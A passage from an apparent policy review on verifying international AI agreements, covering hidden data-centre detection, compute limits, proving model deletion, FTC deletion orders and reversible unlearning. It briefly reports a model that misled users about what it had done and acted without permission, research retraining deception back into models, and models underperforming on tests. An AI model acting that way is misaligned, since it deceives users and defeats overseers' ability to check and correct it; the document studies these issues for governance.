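| Sensors | power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work explains the activity | probably needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | staff can report violations safely | depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
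| Interviews | inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | depends on how well staff can lie |
| Intelligence | agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The authors conclude that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. But they say that states could probably get around the technical layers today, and that much of the technology does not exist or has not been seriously tested. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed. It is better read as a research plan than as evidence that the verification layers would work.

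The layers would be most reassuring if they failed independently. If each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, six independent layers would all miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time. But a power meter can monitor only chips that somebody has found, so assurance about secret data centres comes mainly from tracking chips and from information people provide. If whistleblowers, interviews and informants all depend on the same few employees, and those employees stay silent, those three layers provide little more assurance than one.

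### How small a data centre can be and still be found

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes, assuming that nobody is trying to hide them:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | very large cooling plant | high |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | fairly high |
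| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and hospitals | much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | very low |

The most useful clue to a hidden data centre is its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. A hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like ordinary air conditioning.

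The threshold of 10,000 is based on thin evidence. Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher, wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

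False alarms are also a problem when the search covers a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. For comparison, one estimate is that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, although this is probably too low.

Electricity records can help to sort the leads, since a data centre draws nearly the same amount of power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The utilities own the records, and a state hiding a data centre could alter the records or refuse to hand them over. Satellites show less, but they can observe a site without the state's permission, which makes them more useful when the state is uncooperative.

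Deliberate concealment makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think hiding the largest would be difficult. They stress that the range is very uncertain. Nobody has published a test in which one team hid a data centre and another tried to find it.

Inspectors would need to enter a suspected data centre to settle the suspicion. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which might be as hard to demand for data centres as they have been under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspection would be informative at a large site, because the operator could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed in a few days. However, an operator with a container of 100 chips could truck it away before the inspectors arrived.

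People may be a better source than images. If, for illustration, each employee who knew about a secret site had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 87 per cent with 200 such employees, but under 10 per cent with ten. In Iraq, Libya and Syria, people who knew about the weapons programmes led inspectors to things the inspectors had missed, though in Libya and Syria this happened only after the government fell.

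### The limit decides how hard the search is

Whether a site with 1,000 chips matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Most of the draft agreements set a limit on the number of operations in a training run, and their limits differ by a factor of 1,000. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, H100s would reach them in the following times:

| Limit on a training run | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
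|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 800 years | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Under a limit of 10^27 operations, which two of the proposals chose, a state would need about 100,000 chips to exceed the limit within a year, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site that large. Under a limit of 10^24, a site of 1,000 chips that looks like a hotel from above could exceed the limit in a month, and a single container of chips could do so in ten months.

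The lowest limit is in MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but satellites become fairly reliable only at 625 times that size. The drafters chose a low limit because they want to prevent models that they consider extremely dangerous, and a margin of safety makes sense for that purpose. With a limit this low, however, the treaty could not rely on finding hidden sites and would have to rely on accounting for nearly every chip.

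The draft treaty would move the chips into a limited number of monitored facilities, which none of the other seven proposals requires. Where inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, operators would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This rule is the easiest to verify at a declared site because an idle chip uses almost no power, but it is by far the most burdensome for states and companies that want to use AI for permitted purposes.

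*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, takes a less restrictive approach. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it covers inspectors, cameras, devices on and beside the chip, inspections of chip factories, a register of chip locations and protection for whistleblowers. It does not set a compute limit or propose gathering all the chips in monitored facilities. Baker and colleagues also leave the limit open but restrict their claims to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so their relative optimism is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts about much smaller sites.

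Scher and Thiergart think that states could verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, as long as they had the political will to let inspectors in. Physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden capacity the part of verification most likely to fail first, and Scher and Thiergart also doubt that searching for secret data centres would work. The two papers disagree mainly about whether chip tracking can be complete enough to make such searches unnecessary.

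### Old chips, scattered sites and cheaper training

Tracking chips from the factory doesn't cover those already sold, and that stock is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would have passed 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 1 per cent error in counting it would be 500,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, each year of delay in starting to track chips would multiply the untracked stock by about 2.5.

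Once tracking started, the same growth would help, because chips sold earlier would make up a shrinking share of all the computing power ever sold: 40 per cent after one year, 16 per cent after two and about 6 per cent after three. Chips also wear out, typically after three to six years according to Epoch AI, so a hidden stock would lose its value over time, as Iraq's sarin did, whereas hidden uranium would not. The stock should therefore worry governments less each year if they mainly fear that a rival will secretly overtake them, but if they fear a model that anyone could train with a fixed amount of computing, the old chips remain dangerous for as long as they work.

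Hidden data centres become harder to find as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability halved every year. A model that needed 10,000 chips at the start would need 1,250 after three years and about 300 after five. A site that was usually recognisable in satellite images would shrink to one that looks like any other commercial building. To keep the same ability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and each reduction would bring more sites and more owners under inspection.

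A state could also divide a large training run among several sites. This used to be impractical because distant chips exchange data slowly, but new training methods need less communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

Scattering the chips also creates risks for the violator, because more sites mean more leases, more deliveries and more people who know. If inspectors had just a 5 per cent chance of finding each of 100 sites, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one with a probability above 99 per cent. They would then know that the state had broken the agreement, but would probably have found only about five of the sites. The chances would not be fully independent, because a method that misses one small site is likely to miss others of the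 same design.

All of these calculations concern specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out ordinary processors and gaming graphics cards, and they warn that some future training may run on consumer hardware. A register of AI chips would not list gaming cards, and inspectors could not visit the millions of private households that buy them.

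## Checking that an AI model or ability is gone

A state could let inspectors count every AI chip it owns and still keep a model it had promised to delete. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

### Why the copies cannot be balanced

The material balance works for uranium and missiles because each item has to come from somewhere and can be in only one place. A state that moves a cylinder of uranium to a bunker has one fewer in its store. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place and requires nothing scarce that a supplier would have a record of.

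In an invented example, a developer declares 40 copies of a model: 30 in the data centres that serve its customers, eight backups and two at a partner company. It erases all 40 while inspectors watch, so the balance of declared copies minus erased copies is zero. If an engineer had copied one of the backups a year earlier, there would have been 41 copies, but the balance would still be zero. In South Africa, inspectors could check the declared total of enriched uranium against feed, tails and electricity use. But copying a terabyte takes only a few hours and very little electricity, and the main trace is an entry in the developer's own log, if it keeps one.

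Inspectors who seize a suspicious drive may not recognise what is on it. Investigators often identify a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing a single weight gives the file a completely different hash but barely affects the model. Encryption makes the file look like random data.

Preventing copies is easier than finding them later. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside a data centre that inspectors monitor closely. One way is to limit how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes nearly 12 days to get out, which gives inspectors time to notice. They would then have continuity of knowledge over the model, but only if monitoring began before anyone copied it.

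### Withdrawing, deleting and proving

A company withdraws a model when it stops offering it to users, and deletes it when it erases every copy it knows about. Anyone with an account can confirm a withdrawal, and inspectors with access to the company's systems can watch a deletion, but no known method can prove that no other copies exist.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests it had sometimes misled users about what it had done and carried on with tasks without asking permission. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the company hopes to reuse the base model in future versions of GPT-6. A base model is the general model that developers train further to make a finished product. OpenAI had not promised to delete anything. But if a state agreed to give up such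 a model, inspectors would also have to ask about its base model, the intermediate versions that developers save during training, and any other models trained on its output.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot list everyone who has them. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, and removing them from its website now would not affect the copies that people have downloaded and often modified. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes limits on releasing weights among the ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. Such limits have to apply before publication. Afterwards, an agreement can forbid people to share or run the model, but its drafters should assume that copies exist.

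### Orders to delete models

The nearest legal precedent is in American consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, has required several companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces this remedy to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

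The terms are clearest for Everalbum, which used photos from its app, Ever, in its face-recognition work. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC later made the order final without changing it.

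Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted everything the order covered. It also had to submit a sworn compliance report after a year and keep all records needed to show compliance. The FTC could demand documents within ten days, interview staff who agreed to talk, and send representatives posing as customers. The order did not require an outside expert to examine the company's computers. In 2021 the FTC promised to publish the compliance report with any trade secrets removed, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021).

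The order also let Everalbum keep material that another law required it to preserve, for example as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to describe what it was keeping and why, and, within 30 days of the obligation ending, swear that it had deleted the material. Disarmament inspectors might want a similar exception, since a sealed reference copy would help them recognise other copies, although it would also need to be guarded.

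Other companies had passed data on, including the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC says Rite Aid had to delete the images from its face-recognition system and any algorithms developed with them, and tell third parties to do the same. The HIPAA Journal reports that the company had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to identify and instruct everyone who had received them. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had carried out many security checks on its contractors orally and kept no record of them, which could make it hard to find all the recipients.

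A 2026 case shows how little outsiders may learn about a deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai, a face-recognition company, about three million user photos. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid in March 2026 did not require any deletion, but in April Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. It also told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted the models trained on them. CNA's *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai did not answer when asked how many models there had been or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed or derived versions survive elsewhere.

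The FTC may now use deletion of data or algorithms less often as a remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) lists Amazon, General Motors and Weight Watchers among the companies whose earlier settlements involved such deletions. It quotes a current commissioner, Mark Meador, who said people regard them as "the more extreme measures".

A sworn statement from a company has some value, because its officers can go to prison for lying and a former employee can expose them. A government's sworn statement would have much less value, because no American court is likely to try a government for perjury. For an international agreement, the more useful parts of these orders are the definition that covers models built only partly on the forbidden data and the duty to trace third parties.

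### Proving that a device is empty

Computer scientists have developed ways to check that data has been erased without relying on the owner's word. One is a proof of secure erasure, in which a device gives a verifier evidence that it has just wiped its memory. In the simplest version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory, then sends queries that the device can answer only if it has stored all of that data. A device that had secretly kept a terabyte of old data would not have room for all the new data.

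The device could cheat if a second computer stored the random data and supplied the answers. Most earlier software methods therefore assumed that the device had no outside contact during the test. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) designed three protocols and proved them secure even with an outside helper, provided that communication with the helper is relatively slow. An answer from the helper would then arrive too late.

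These methods could make the destruction of declared copies much more convincing than Iraq's unwitnessed demolitions, after which inspectors had to dig for engine parts. But the verifier needs to know which device to test and how much memory it has. If a data centre declares 100 drives and they all pass, the tests don't rule out another drive in an employee's desk or a copy sent abroad the day before.

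A related approach checks the training data instead of the device. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes how a developer can prove cryptographically that it trained a new model without data someone asked it to remove. This would help a customer who wants her photos left out, but the proof does not show that the developer erased the old model, which could remain on another computer.

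### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A state might keep its models but promise that none of them has a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Inspectors could then test the models instead of searching for files. They would know a model has the ability if it breaks into a test network, but if it fails, they would know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given.

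Suppose a model succeeds at a particular break-in once in every 200 attempts. If inspectors try 100 times, there is a 61 per cent chance that they will see only failures. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Better instructions, software for scanning networks, or a few days of further training on examples of successful attacks might raise the success rate. Inspectors can try all of these, but they cannot know what a more skilled team would manage next year. A model may also perform below its ability on a test.

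Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so he thinks test results under an agreement could prompt an investigation but not provide definitive evidence. An unexpected improvement in a state's models might mean that the state was doing forbidden research, but researchers also cannot reliably predict how much a permitted change will improve a model.

Inspectors also need to know they are testing the right model, since a state could submit a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected part of the processor that would run only code both sides had approved and could confirm that the tested weights were the ones in use. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. Baker and colleagues note that even if a model verifiably scores below an agreed limit, someone still has to show that the limit corresponds to the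 danger governments are worried about.

### Unlearned abilities that come back

Instead of deleting a model, a developer can train it to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest, which researchers call unlearning. They test whether the knowledge is gone by briefly training the model again and seeing how quickly the knowledge returns. If training on a few examples restores knowledge that those examples do not contain, it was probably still in the weights.

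*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied this test to 11 versions of a small Llama 3.1 model that had undergone different unlearning procedures. The researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons or attack computers. One common procedure, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representation of the dangerous material. After modest retraining, the RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant of it regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. A ruined model would satisfy a verifier, but its owner would have no reason to keep it, so ruining a model is closer to deleting it than to removing a single ability.

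How much removed knowledge retraining restores depends on the data used. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a small number of examples from the removed subject, or from closely related material, fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated Wikipedia text did not. Retraining on biology also restored some knowledge of hacking. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retraining on indirect substitutes recovered far less than retraining on the removed examples. With enough rounds of training, however, the knowledge returned under every method it tested, and the methods differed only in how quickly this happened.

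A removed behaviour can return suddenly during retraining. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed a tendency to deceive from two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, and then tried to train it back in. After retraining on ten examples, one version gave deceptive answers to 2.2 and 3.3 per cent of new questions in two runs. After 25 examples, it did so for 88.3 per cent. The researchers also trained a version to resist such retraining. In QwQ, deception stayed at about 4 per cent after ten examples but exceeded 80 per cent after 25. In R1, the added resistance still halved the deception that returned. An inspector who stopped at ten examples would have reached the wrong conclusion about QwQ.

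However, some evidence suggests that some methods remove knowledge instead of just blocking it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics from a model and retrained it on two of them. The model then correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Within one topic, retraining on ten questions brought back only one of the ten others. These results are much better than those for RMU.

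But separate facts may be easier to remove for good than a technical skill, because knowing one historical date does not help with another, whereas much of what a hacker needs is in ordinary programming manuals. A state that wanted the ability back would also have the original material and could train for far more than 1,000 steps. It might not need to retrain anything, because the developer has the full model before unlearning begins and can keep a copy. Even if inspectors found that unlearning had worked perfectly on the model they were given, they would still have to find any copies.

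### Verifying a ban on research

A state that deletes a model can train another if it still has the chips and knows how. Some proposed agreements would therefore restrict research as well, including work on methods that make models more capable or cheaper to train. Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms for verifying such restrictions, without deciding which research a treaty should ban. Twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves, such as the leading AI companies, and include resident auditors and automated review of their code. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The remaining eight are for secret projects:

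| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | secure channels, rewards, asylum for informants and their families | somebody who knows has to be willing to talk |
| Intelligence on known targets | intercepts, informants, records of hiring and chip rentals | misses people nobody suspects |
| Intelligence to find unknown targets | agencies look for people and groups likely to do such work | research leaves few physical traces |
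| Interviews | inspectors question researchers and officials | people can lie |
| International search warrants | inspectors search premises, files and computers | the state has to let them in |
| Orders from leaders | leaders tell staff at every level to refuse and report illegal work | discourages secret work but does not detect it |
| Lie detection | a further check during interviews | scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable |
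| Sting operations | undercover agents offer illegal work or ask to rent chips | catches only those who accept |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would work best. He points to an American financial regulator that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, which is a small enough group to watch. He expects that making such research a crime would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative.

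Experiments on new methods need far less computing than training a leading model. Scher cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a larger cluster to test its own. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters, they can look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. The team would then have to expose its discovery or use it only on its own few chips.

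The plan depends heavily on people, which could become a weakness. At present a secret project needs both experts and chips, and an expert may talk. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed, a project might need only chips and a capable model. Few employees would then be able to report it or answer inspectors' questions. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. His paper lists candidate methods, some of which he says may prove undesirable, and reports no trials of how often they would catch a violator.

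### How much a surviving copy matters

The best argument against insisting on proof that every copy of a model is gone is that a copy does nothing until somebody runs it. If inspectors monitored nearly all the chips and allowed them to run only approved models, a hidden copy would be of little use. Scher makes a similar point about automated research, which would require both the weights of a capable model and unmonitored chips. Companies can also limit access to models they run themselves by refusing dangerous requests and blocking users who persist.

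Whoever runs a stolen or published copy can remove those access limits. Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-equipped state. He also notes that copy protection on films and software, the nearest precedent for allowing only approved models on a chip, has a poor record.

Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold the terabyte model from the start of this section. MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest of the proposals, would not monitor clusters of 16 or fewer H100s.

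A copy on 16 chips could answer one person's questions about making a pathogen, and no limit on large clusters would prevent that. Attacking thousands of networks at once or doing the work of a large research staff would take many more chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding. Limits on compute are therefore a reasonable substitute for proof of deletion where the danger comes from using a model on a large scale, but not where a single answer is enough to cause harm.

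A hidden copy of a model would normally lose value because newer models soon overtake it. If an agreement stopped the development of better models, the copy would remain among the most capable in the world for as long as the agreement held, so a state would have more reason to keep one.
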